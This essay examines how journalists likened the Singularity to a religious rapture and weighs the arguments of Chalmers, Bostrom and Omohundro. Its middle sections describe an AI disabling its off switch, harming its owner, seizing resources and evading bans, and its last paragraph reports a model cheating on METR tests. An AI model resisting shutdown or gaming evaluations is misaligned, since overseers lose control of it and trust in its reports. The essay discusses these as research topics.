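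Some critics of the Singularity also noticed the problem. Fish (2011), in *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords*, wrote that reporters tie the Singularity to transhumanism because they ask Kurzweil about both, although a person can want to improve the human body without expecting superhuman machines. In his next sentence, though, he conflated two other ideas, the Rapture and a machine takeover, when he called the arrival of superhuman AI "a kind of Rapture during which clever machines take over from their human masters".

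The complaint that journalists merged different views of the singularity still holds. Maisonneuve, a general magazine, did better that same summer by following the idea from Vinge to Yudkowsky as well as to Kurzweil. But the movement was partly to blame, because people who disagreed about nearly everything used one word for what they expected. A member of LessWrong suggested in 2010 that the Singularity Institute might have to drop the term, since people now associated it with "utopian futurist storytelling". Someone replied that the institute would have to change its name, which it later did. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he had stopped using the word because it carried "too many mutually incompatible meanings".

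### Why a likeness to religion doesn't refute a forecast

Anyone who rejects a claim because of where it came from or why people like it commits the genetic fallacy. Suppose a man dreams that his brakes are failing and believes it. His reason is bad, but the brakes may still be failing, and a mechanic can check them.

Horgan had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from war and climate change, and he asked Yudkowsky why that view was wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to "forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". What happens when a machine improves itself depends on how much each improvement helps it find the next one. Some people would find the idea a comforting escape whether the process sped up or stalled, so their escapism is very weak evidence either way. Yudkowsky was applying Bayes's theorem, the rule for how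 far evidence should change a belief. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. He added that the right way to reject goblins in the closet is to open the closet, not to notice what sort of people believe in goblins.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, but he may not have won over the audience. After his 2008 interview with Horgan, a member of LessWrong called Horgan a sloppy thinker but thought Horgan had won the contest over credibility. The member described the charge of apocalyptic religion as "particularly devastating in its own somewhat illogical way".

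The charge of fallacy applies only to writers who moved from "this resembles a religion" to "this is false", and many who made the comparison did not. Geraci, who made the most thorough comparison, left open whether the forecasts were plausible. Motives are also relevant when readers have to rely on somebody's word. Most newspaper readers can't assess claims about machine intelligence, so they have to decide whom to trust, and it is reasonable for them to give less weight to the word of a man who badly wants to see his dead father again. Motives stop being relevant once somebody sets out an argument that others can examine.

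*The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, called derision of the Singularity "inapposite", arguing that the arguments for it are fascinating and its consequences would be serious. Neither reason makes the event more likely, but both are good reasons to examine the arguments closely, as Chalmers had already done.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

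Chalmers, who is best known for his work on consciousness, wrote his paper after the organisers of the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York invited him to speak. He noted that most earlier discussion had taken place outside universities, and he wanted to put the argument in a form that would show opponents exactly what they had to deny.

David Chalmers defined three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. If all three premises of his argument are true, there will be superintelligence.

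| Premise | Main reason for it | What a critic could say without mentioning religion |
|---|---|---|
| There will be AI, before long | The brain is a machine, and people will learn to copy it; blind evolution produced intelligence, so designers should manage it too | Nobody will be able to copy the brain, or evolution needed more luck than people can reproduce |
| If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after | Engineers can usually improve a program or a learning method that works | Human intelligence lies close to a limit, or to the limit of what people can build |
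| If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after | Good's feedback loop | Each improvement is smaller than the last, or a cleverer machine is no better at design |

Each premise of Chalmers's argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

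For decades, philosophers had disputed the premise that AI will arrive. Roger Penrose argued that no computer could reproduce human thought, because the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary program can simulate. Chalmers answered that if the brain uses such processes, engineers could build machines that use them too. John Searle argued that a perfect copy of a brain's behaviour might have no mind. Chalmers set this aside by defining intelligence as behaviour, since a machine that acts with superhuman intelligence would transform the world whether or not it is conscious. He thought the strongest remaining objection was that a non-physical mind moves the brain. He saw little evidence for this but did not consider the matter closed. Belief in a soul would therefore count against one of the premises of the argument for the Singularity.

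The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Sexual reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but people can't produce geniuses by getting better at it. Similarly, a more exact copy of a brain would still only be as clever as the original. The makers of a program or a learning algorithm, however, can normally find ways to improve it. Chalmers thought that at least one improvable method would exist, and that copied brains would help people find it if they didn't have it already.

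Chalmers called the crucial assumption behind the last premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, then after 49 generations the machines would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as their first designers. If returns diminish instead, so that a gain of 10 percent leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point. Both series begin with the same machine, so building it would not show which series would follow. Chalmers thought proportionate gains were somewhat plausible. His example was Alan Turing, who was only modestly better than an average person at designing things but designed a computer, while the average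 person designs nothing of importance.

A critic can also accept that some ability would grow explosively but deny that other abilities would grow with it. Machines might become superb programmers without getting any better at making peace. Chalmers called it a substantive open question whether growth in one ability would lead to growth in others.

He discussed uploading in a separate part of the paper, where he asked whether an uploaded person would be conscious and would still be the same person. Someone could accept all three premises and still think that uploading kills the person. IEEE Spectrum presented uploading as "the creed of the singularitarians", which makes a separate and optional belief look like the core of the argument.

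Many critics attacked the argument without calling it a religion. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present it in a talk and complained on the website of IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The paper does define them, although a standard such as "as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse" is hard to measure. Chalmers offered a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It requires only that people can build machines that are better than they are at some ability, such as programming, and that this ability helps those machines build even better programmers.

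Fish objected that solving a puzzle in half the time doesn't make anyone twice as clever. Chalmers had already agreed that speed alone does not count as intelligence. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had argued that even a chess-playing robot might resist being turned off because of the nature of goal-driven systems. Fish, a programmer, replied that such a robot wouldn't know how to override its own power settings unless somebody told it. His objection holds for a program with fixed abilities, but it is weaker against the kind of machine at issue, which can learn about its own hardware. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson granted that superintelligent AI was possible within a century. He thought it was less likely than Kurzweil's readers supposed, and that it did not excuse neglecting war or poverty.

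Chalmers's paper drew 26 contributions to a symposium, which he answered in *The Singularity: A Reply*. Reporters could have found many sceptics with specific objections among the contributors.

### A rapture with nobody guaranteed a place

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute were more cautious than Chalmers about whether superintelligence would come, but bolder about what it would mean. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), they reviewed the evidence for and against three claims. They said there is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100, and that if people do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. They also said that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously.

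The first two claims are about probabilities, so a reader can doubt them to different degrees. Someone who gives each a probability of one half would put the probability of an explosion, this century or later, at about 25 percent, and might still think it worth preparing for. The claim about destruction and benefit goes beyond Chalmers, who declined to say whether an explosion would be good or bad. A critic could deny it by arguing that a superintelligence would be harmless without special effort, or that no amount of effort could control one. A critic who made the second argument would agree with the institute about the danger but not about the usefulness of its work.

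Believers in the Rapture hold that God will certainly act and that the faithful will be safe. Muehlhauser and Salamon claimed no such certainty, and an explosion that destroyed everything would not spare the people who had predicted it. Chalmers's conclusion was also conditional, but *Businessweek* wrote that the nerd rapture "will occur". In restating Chalmers's conclusion, Prinz (2013) described superintelligence as likely but not inevitable, and thought that nobody alive today would see it unless people found ways to extend life dramatically. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles were motivational, since people or machines might decide not to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, most expected that the American government would not prevent the research, because a foreign power might succeed first if it did.

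Yudkowsky was blunter, telling Horgan that outcomes "are not good by default" and that good ones would need hard work that the people in charge might have no immediate reason to do. He also said his institute's efforts would turn out to be pointless if there were no intelligence explosion, if the methods engineers develop for weaker AI worked well enough on stronger AI, or if every sufficiently advanced machine turned out to be nice.

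The hard work Chalmers had in mind was technical. He explained that early design decisions could matter so much because a machine that values scientific progress will tend to build successors that value it too, so the first machine's values may shape everything that follows. He discussed building systems that answer questions and have no goals of their own, but doubted that this would suffice for ever, because somebody would eventually build machines with goals. Machines based on human brains would probably inherit human values, including the bad ones, but people at least understand those. For other machines, designers would have to choose the values and find a way to build them in. Chalmers referred readers to the Singularity Institute's book-length "Creating Friendly AI" for more detail. He also warned that commercial and military competition might lead designers to ignore such precautions.

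This complaint holds for the institute, which *Businessweek* was writing about, but not for Kurzweil, who named a year and expected a happy result. A defender of the religious reading could still point to the enormous benefit that Muehlhauser and Salamon promised and call the safety researchers saviours, as Thelot did. But Muehlhauser and Salamon promised that benefit only if particular research succeeds, and by that standard a team working on a malaria vaccine also promises salvation.

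### Accurate and still unfair

The LessWrong discussion of the *Businessweek* article, titled *SingInst Bloomberg coverage link*, is the best record of how the institute's supporters reacted. One called the paragraph about nerd rapture a straw man, "past the point where embellishment becomes deception". Another, with experience of badly paid journalism, almost admired the writer for doing so much damage in so few sentences, and in a way that would be hard to complain about to her editor.

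"Straw man" doesn't quite fit, because it means a weak version of a position set up to be knocked down, and the magazine went on to treat the institute with respect. In a more useful exchange about the comparison with Kaczynski, the Unabomber, somebody asked whether the critics had read him. One member, relying on an uncertain memory from about ten years earlier, said his manifesto does mention the enslavement of humanity as one possible result of keeping modern technology, so the comparison may have been correct. Another member replied that being "technically accurate" didn't stop it from poisoning the well, or giving an audience a reason to distrust people before they have spoken.

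That reply is right. Many people have worried about machines that people can't control. The magazine could have written, just as truthfully, that the same prospect had worried Vinge, a mathematics professor, and readers would then have associated the institute with him. Mentioning Kaczynski gave readers no evidence about whether the worry was sound, and mainly associated a research charity with a murderer.

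Other members of the forum were pleased. One thought the article was still among the best mainstream journalism on existential risk (the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects), though another replied that this was "really not saying a lot". The reader who had expected an attack after the opening took the respectful second half as a sign that the institute was becoming known as the "respectable, sane, not-Ray-Kurzweil" voice on the subject. The charge of prejudice holds only against the paragraph. These comments came from a handful of people, nearly all sympathetic to the institute, so they can't show how ordinary readers took it. But these people had every reason to find fault, which makes their praise for the rest of the article more convincing.

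Anyone who wanted a correction could have sought one through a member who worked for the same employer as the journalist and offered to pass on "suggestions" by email.

### The believers' language and the reporter's word limit

Some believers made the religious comparison very hard to resist. In *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, the pseudonymous writer Singularity Utopia (2011) asked journalists to expose the comparison as a smear, arguing that a cheetah and a car are both fast, but a car is not a cheetah. The logic is fine, although most reporters had written only that the Singularity was *like* a rapture. In the same essay, the writer looked forward to living for ever, travelling freely to any planet and making any product at home for nothing, and declared that people would "supersede God's hypothetical supernatural powers". A reporter who quoted these claims accurately could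 have made the movement sound like a religion.

Members of LessWrong had found something similar the year before, a Facebook group that asked its supporters to send "singularity messages" to friends or strangers at 8:45 in the evening on the first day of every month. The group chose that time, 20:45 on a 24-hour clock, because it expected the Singularity by 2045. It listed Aubrey de Grey, the biologist whom Grossman interviewed for *Time*, as an administrator. "Seriously, this practically is religion," one LessWrong member wrote, and called it embarrassing to be associated with. So the institute's own supporters used the comparison when they thought it fitted. They objected when it was applied to people who gave no date and promised no paradise, a distinction any reporter could have learned by asking.

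Lack of space is a better defence, since general readers don't need the proportionality thesis and a magazine paragraph can't cover three schools and their disagreements. But *Time* listed four very different outcomes, from becoming cyborgs to annihilation, in four consecutive sentences. The *Businessweek* sentence is 46 words long. A 33-word version could have left out the rapture and still been alarming enough for a magazine: "The institute's researchers think machines that can design better machines may one day far outstrip people, which could kill everyone or do great good, depending on whether anyone learns to control them first."

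## Whether the arguments predict slavery, extinction or neither

In *Businessweek*'s worst case, machines outpace people, enslave them, get bored and kill them. Good argued for the first step in 1965, and several researchers have since argued that the last is possible. Enslavement and boredom have much less support. Slavery makes economic sense only while people can do some work more cheaply than machines can, and the case for extinction doesn't depend on boredom.

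### How a harmless goal could kill people

The usual argument starts with a machine that isn't hostile to people. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that even a machine with a harmless goal will cause harm unless its designers take care to prevent it. His example was a chess-playing robot, which he described more fully in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013).

The robot's only goal is to win as many games as it can against good players, so it takes whichever action it expects to produce the most wins. Suppose, with invented figures, that it expects to win 1,000 games a year for ten years, but there is a 50 percent chance its owner will unplug it tomorrow. Its expected total is 5,000 wins. Disabling the switch would take up time in which it could have won ten games, but would raise the total to 9,990, so the robot would do it even if it had no fear of death.

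If the robot expects its owner to keep trying, it gains more by stopping him permanently than by stopping him once, and its goal gives it no reason not to murder him. It would also have reason to break into computers and rob banks, because more computing power and money for chess tutors would help it win.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said that they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. He doubted that a simple prohibition would work. In the conference transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he said that an intelligent machine would treat any barrier as another problem to solve. If its designers forbade it to change its own code, it might build a second machine to run the changed code. He preferred to give machines cooperative goals, backed by laws and enforcement.

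Omohundro wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the argument about the off switch to friends, while some adults at Omohundro's lectures had stood up, red in the face, and screamed. The argument is simple, but it applies only to a machine that plans ahead, understands that it has a switch and cares about nothing except its goal.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) split the argument into two theses, which Bostrom used again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a machine is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be, meaning the goal it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a machine could be a brilliant planner whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand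 on the island of Boracay.

Bostrom gave several reasons why a very intelligent machine might not act morally, although many people expect such a being to work out what is right and then do it. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, so a machine could know every moral truth and not act on any of them. If Hume was wrong, a strong enough desire might still override the machine's moral beliefs. Or the machine might lack whatever ability people use to grasp moral truths and still plan extremely well.

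Bostrom also borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a twinge next Wednesday. That preference may well be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning his schedule around it.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which goals an intelligent machine could have, not how likely anyone is to build one with a dangerous goal. Designers don't choose goals at random. But Bostrom did see a reason to worry, because a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare.

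His other thesis, instrumental convergence, is about the "instrumental goals" described in the *New Yorker* profile, which help with almost any final goal. Bostrom listed survival, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a modest final goal could create an unlimited demand for resources. Suppose a machine has to make 32 paper clips. After finishing, it still can't be certain that it made 32 good ones. Each further check would make it slightly more certain, and could use more equipment. If checking doesn't interfere with any of its other goals, the machine has no reason to stop.

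Bostrom applied the argument to people in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Ten years earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002), he had imagined people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

The machine in that story isn't bored with making paper clips. Boredom gives people a reason to drop one activity and look for another, so a machine that could get bored might be less dangerous. Bostrom objected to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests that the machine feels an urge, as a person feels a craving. He pointed out that people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it.

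Neither thesis shows that people would die. Bostrom wrote that a machine might find that promoting human welfare was the best way to reach its goal, although its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to do better without people. He thought that machines with powerful rivals, or with no cheap way to gather resources, might have less reason to expand. A machine might also find a short cut. Omohundro noted in his talk that if designers tell the chess robot to make its win counter as high as possible, it can simply change the number without playing any chess. (It would still have a reason to protect the counter.)

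The argument also assumes that the machine's final goals stay fixed and outweigh everything else. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) noted that Bostrom relied on such goals when he answered objections to the orthogonality thesis, and that he claimed only that a machine *could* have them. Human goals are less stable. Bostrom gave the example of someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to value it when it arrives. If real machines' goals turn out to be that changeable, the argument is much weaker, though a machine with changeable goals isn't obviously safe either. The outcome is therefore about as open as Vinge left it, with both extinction and a happy future still possible.

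### What a slave would cost

A machine that had a use for human labour might keep people alive and force them to work. Whether that would pay depends on whether keeping a person costs less than running a machine that does the same job.

| | Enslaved person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Daily running costs | $15 for food, shelter and medicine; $15 for guards | $10 for electricity and repairs |
| Daily share of purchase price | None | $20 |
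| Total cost per day | $30 | $30 |
| Hours worked per day | 12 | 22 |
| Pieces made per hour | 50 | 100 |
| Pieces made per day | 600 | 2,200 |
| Cost per piece | 5 cents | 1.4 cents |

The person and the robot cost the same to keep, but the robot makes more than three times as many pieces. An owner who spent the person's upkeep on a second robot would gain 1,600 pieces a day.

This result depends on the price of robots. The $20 a day is the cost of a $36,500 robot spread over five years. If the robot cost $400,000, each piece it made would cost about 10 cents, and the enslaved person would be cheaper. The two would break even at a robot price of $182,500.

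A slow worker can still be worth keeping when fast ones are scarce. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary may still employ him, because her time is better spent operating. Similarly, an owner who couldn't get any more robots would keep the person as long as 600 pieces were worth more than $30. But an intelligence explosion would tend to end the scarcity, because machines that design better machines would presumably also find cheaper ways to make them, while people would still need about as much food and sleep as before.

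A machine that no longer needed its human slaves might free them rather than kill them. It would have a reason to kill them only if they also threatened it or were using something it could use, such as farmland.

Since the orthogonality thesis allows almost any goal, a machine could also have keeping slaves as its final goal. But somebody would have to give it that goal, on purpose or by mistake, and the argument about resources gives no reason to expect that. Omohundro came closest to predicting slavery when he listed "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder" as ways a machine might take other people's resources. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* mentions permanent enslavement, alongside genocide, as an example of a disaster from which the victims never recover, but it does so to explain how severe a disaster can be. Its description of the danger from a badly programmed superintelligence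 involves a death, not enslavement.

### Samuel Butler's patient slaves

One of the earliest versions of the slavery story assumed that people would stay useful for as long as machines needed human labor. Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, told it in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch in June 1863. He applied Darwin's theory of evolution to clocks and steam engines and concluded that people were creating their own successors. He predicted that machines would one day stand above people as people stand above horses and dogs, and that people would feed and repair them as "patient slaves".

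Butler expected the machines' human slaves to live well. He wrote that people on the whole treat their farm animals kindly, and that machines would have the same reason to treat people kindly, because they would need people to build, fuel and mend them. He also described the machines' minds as perpetually calm, so they wouldn't get bored.

Butler also saw that this protection might not last. Machines were already helping to make other machines, and if they could ever reproduce by themselves, they would no longer need people as slaves. He thought that day was remote, so his letter predicts slavery rather than extinction.

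Something similar could happen early in an intelligence explosion. A program that can design a better computer chip would still need people to dig up copper and build factories until robots could do those jobs cheaply. But it wouldn't have to use force. Trade comes first in Omohundro's list, and a program with money could hire workers, who might not know that a program was paying them. They would be employees, but they might not be safe, because the program could stop needing them.

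Butler ended his letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. In January 2025, Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* reposted a report from the technology site Ars Technica that described the letter as possibly the first published argument for stopping technological progress to keep machines from dominating humanity. According to the report, Butler later publicly embraced this position.

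Butler was one of the first people to warn that machines would enslave humanity, but he may not have meant it. When he used the idea again in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, some critics thought he was mocking Darwin. In a private letter to Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called the theory that machines would supplant people "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it "for mere fun", to show how easily a clever writer can make nonsense plausible. He was anxious not to offend Darwin, which may have affected how he put it.

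### Rebellious robots and films

In *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Karel Čapek's play of 1920, robots are artificial workers whom people keep as slaves and also use as soldiers. A scientist secretly makes a few hundred of them partly human, and these lead a revolt. By then the human race has become superfluous. According to *RUR*, a university's web page about the play, the robots issue a manifesto in which they order the extermination of humanity and add, "Work must not cease!"

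The robots spare only Alquist, a builder who still works with his hands. The formula for making robots has been burned, and he spends his days trying to reconstruct it. His position is much like that of Butler's slaves, because the robots still depend on a human to keep their kind going. Čapek's play contains both slavery and extermination, as *Businessweek*'s sentence does, but in the play the slaves kill their masters.

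*The Terminator* (1984) is closer to the magazine's version. A military computer network called Skynet tries to wipe out humanity, and a soldier from the future says the machines kept some prisoners alive to load bodies. People who work on AI risk often reject the comparison because, they say, Skynet hates humanity and a real machine wouldn't. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, checked the dialogue and found no hatred in it. In the first film, Skynet decides to exterminate people because it sees them all as a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. Omohundro's chess robot would have the same reason to fight back.

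skluug suggested that the critics may be thinking of *The Matrix* (1999), in which a machine gives an impassioned speech calling humanity a plague. The film also has the best-known modern picture of mass captivity, in which machines keep people unconscious in pods and use their bodies for power. This makes even less economic sense than the enslaved worker in the table, because a body can't keep giving out more energy than it takes in as food, and the machines would do better to burn the food.

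Yudkowsky objected to starting from films, even when a film gets the motive right. He thought people who bring up *The Terminator* know it is fiction but reason as though it had happened on another planet and might happen here. A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes and admit to not knowing, while a storyteller has to pick one outcome and fill in the details. So anyone who begins by asking whether machines will put people in pods has chosen one very specific future out of an enormous number, without any evidence for it.

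Yudkowsky also quoted Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct and nothing replaces it, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch. This may help explain why slavery is so common in stories about machines, since enslaved characters can rebel but a sudden extinction ends the plot.

In 2018 Yudkowsky told the interviewer Sam Harris that people on all sides of the debate were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. skluug quoted the interview in a post and replied that the danger does resemble the film and that denying this is dishonest. If someone says the danger is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines killing everybody, listeners will wonder what they have misunderstood.

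Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, illustrates Omohundro's argument that an advanced AI would tend to resist being switched off, but the films are not evidence for that argument. They also leave out most of what superintelligence would mean, because they show people and machines fighting a fairly even war. A machine far cleverer than people would probably not give them the chance to fight.

### What Kaczynski wrote

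Ted Kaczynski, whose worries *Businessweek* had likened to the Singularity Institute's, did write about intelligent machines. Bill Joy reprinted the relevant passage of Kaczynski's manifesto in Wired's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) and said it had troubled him. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) complained that "sensationalists", or perhaps business rivals of Joy's company, had pounced on the quotation, although Joy was mainly worried about destructive technologies that copy themselves.

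Kaczynski began by supposing that computer scientists succeed in making machines that do everything better than people can. Either the machines would then make their own decisions, or people would keep control of them. If the machines made their own decisions, he thought it would be impossible to guess how they would behave, but the human race would be at their mercy.

In the passage as Wired (2000) printed it, Kaczynski suggested that people might "drift" into depending on machines so heavily that they would have no practical choice but to accept every decision the machines made. He said he was not predicting that machines would deliberately seize power or that people would deliberately surrender it.

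*Businessweek* was right that Kaczynski worried about losing control to machines, but the passage doesn't support the rest of the magazine's sentence. Nobody in the passage is captured or slaughtered, and the machines need no motive. The passage is closer to the end of Butler's letter, where he wrote that if people find it impossible to give up their machines, their servitude has already begun. The LessWrong member who vaguely remembered enslavement in the manifesto was about right if that kind of dependence counts as slavery.

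If people kept control, Kaczynski expected a small elite to hold it. His premise implies that this elite would not need anyone else's labour. But people have enslaved one another for status and the pleasure of being obeyed, as well as for profit. A ruler with an army of obedient machines might want subjects who produced nothing, and the costs in the table would not deter him. This is the most likely way for AI to lead to something that could fairly be called slavery. It doesn't require a machine with its own aims, and an AI far short of superintelligence might be enough.

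## Whether the belief was faith without evidence

A superintelligence can pose these dangers only if somebody can build one. Writers who mocked the Singularity in the 2000s and early 2010s usually assumed that nothing in AI research pointed toward superintelligence. By late 2026, there was enough evidence to check much of that assumption.

Whether the belief was faith without evidence depends on which belief journalists were mocking. A machine has general ability if it can do most kinds of mental work. An intelligence explosion also requires each gain to help produce the next. Mind uploading is a separate claim, since a machine could be highly intelligent without bringing uploading any closer.

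A forecast can also come true by luck, so even if Kurzweil turns out to be right about 2029, he may have had poor reasons for the forecast in 2005.

### The dated claims

In Popular Science, Sofge based his charge that belief in the singularity was faith partly on the record of earlier forecasters. In 1957 the computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1967, thirty years too early. In 1965 he predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1970 that human-level machine intelligence was three to eight years away. Sofge thought Vinge and Kurzweil were repeating the mistake, "lacking evidence of the coming explosion in machine intelligence". He quoted Ramez Naam as saying, "We're not actually trending towards general AI".

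In January 2012, Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote in Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* that "we are centuries away from AI matching human intelligence". His main reason was that scientists had the wiring diagram of a roundworm's entire nervous system and still had no idea how the worm "thinks". He also distrusted anyone who expects the biggest event in history to happen in his own lifetime. Scott Aaronson had been even more pessimistic in *The Singularity Is Far*. If forced to guess, he said, he would expect "many more centuries or millennia" of work, though he allowed for surprises.

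In *Singular Simplicity*, part of *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 special report, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) denied that technology was speeding up at all. His grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, had seen the arrival of electric light, cars, antibiotics and the atomic bomb, while Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen computers get faster. The economist Robin Hanson took the Singularity seriously and thought machines with human-level minds could make the world economy double every month or even every week. But in *Economics Of The Singularity*, from the same report, he called an explosion driven by ever-cleverer designs unlikely "anytime soon". He guessed that copying a human brain offered the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century.

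| Who and when | Claim | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any human work within 20 years | Refuted |
| Minsky, 1970 | Human-level machine intelligence in three to eight years | Refuted |
| Vinge, 1993 | People will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years | Refuted, unless "means" covers early versions of today's methods |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
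| Kurzweil, 2005 | Machines will match human intelligence by 2029 | Open, and far more plausible than it was in 2014 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity will come in 2045, after which people need not die | Open |
| Nordmann, 2008 | Technology is not speeding up | Open, because nobody agrees how to measure technology as a whole |
| Hanson, 2008 | An intelligence explosion is unlikely "anytime soon" | Borne out, if "soon" meant the next 15 years or so |
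| Aaronson, 2008 | Human-level AI is many centuries or millennia away | Open, but doing badly |
| Shermer, 2012 | Human-level AI is centuries away | Open, but doing badly |
| Sofge, 2014 | There is no evidence of a coming explosion | Largely borne out in 2014, out of date by 2026 |
| Naam, 2014 | AI is not becoming more general | Refuted |

The only reason not to call Shermer's and Aaronson's guesses refuted is that people still disagree about whether anyone has built a human-level machine. Their guesses were also harder to test than the ones they criticised. Kurzweil's first predicted date, 2029, is close enough for people to check, but Shermer's was so distant that no reader of *Scientific American* would have lived to see him proved right.

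Nordmann's argument about his grandmother works against Kurzweil's school but doesn't address the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky had made much the same point when he told Horgan that the changes before 1970 were bigger than those after it.

### One system, many kinds of work

In 2014, Naam used IBM's Watson to explain what he meant by specialised systems. Watson had beaten the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy*, but it couldn't play chess or drive a car. A program that did several unrelated jobs well would therefore have been evidence against his view.

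OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its September 2026 model, gives examples of the model's work, including a circuit board, a game, an American tax return and a legal document. OpenAI also reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The company claims 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar environments for itself. OpenAI is selling the model, so the scores may be inflated, but the range of work is still far wider than Watson's.

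In November a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have used Claude, the company's AI model, to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If the proof holds, it will be hard to argue that such systems only memorise. Without waiting to see whether it does, the economist Noah Smith wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, that artificial general intelligence "is certainly here", because AI keeps catching up on the mental tasks people still do better almost as soon as anyone identifies them.

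*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new tests by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Some of the tests called for judgement rather than a checkable answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model intensively on mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Such training is harder when success is vague or takes years to appear, as with choosing a research direction.

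Naam's statement was about the trend, though, and a system can become much more general without being good at everything. On that point the sceptics of 2014 were wrong. Sofge was wrong about the route as well. He thought that, with few exceptions, the path to superhuman machines ran through an understanding of the human brain, and he ridiculed the hope that sheer processing power would be enough. Engineers built language models without understanding the brain, by training them on enormous quantities of text with enormous computing power. (They also needed better learning methods, so power alone was not the whole story.)

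None of this makes Kurzweil's confidence reasonable in hindsight. Yudkowsky made the best point about evidence at the time, in a comment under Aaronson's 2008 post. He argued that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible when it was a hundred years away, and still looked that way when it was five years away. If he was right, the beliefs that AI would arrive in 2029 and that it would take centuries were equally short of evidence. People who said only that it might come this century needed much less evidence.

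### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. Its researchers time people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then find the length of task that a model completes half the time. A ten-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person ten hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models reached about one working week in November and that the figure was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

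The measurement is less reliable than it sounds. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

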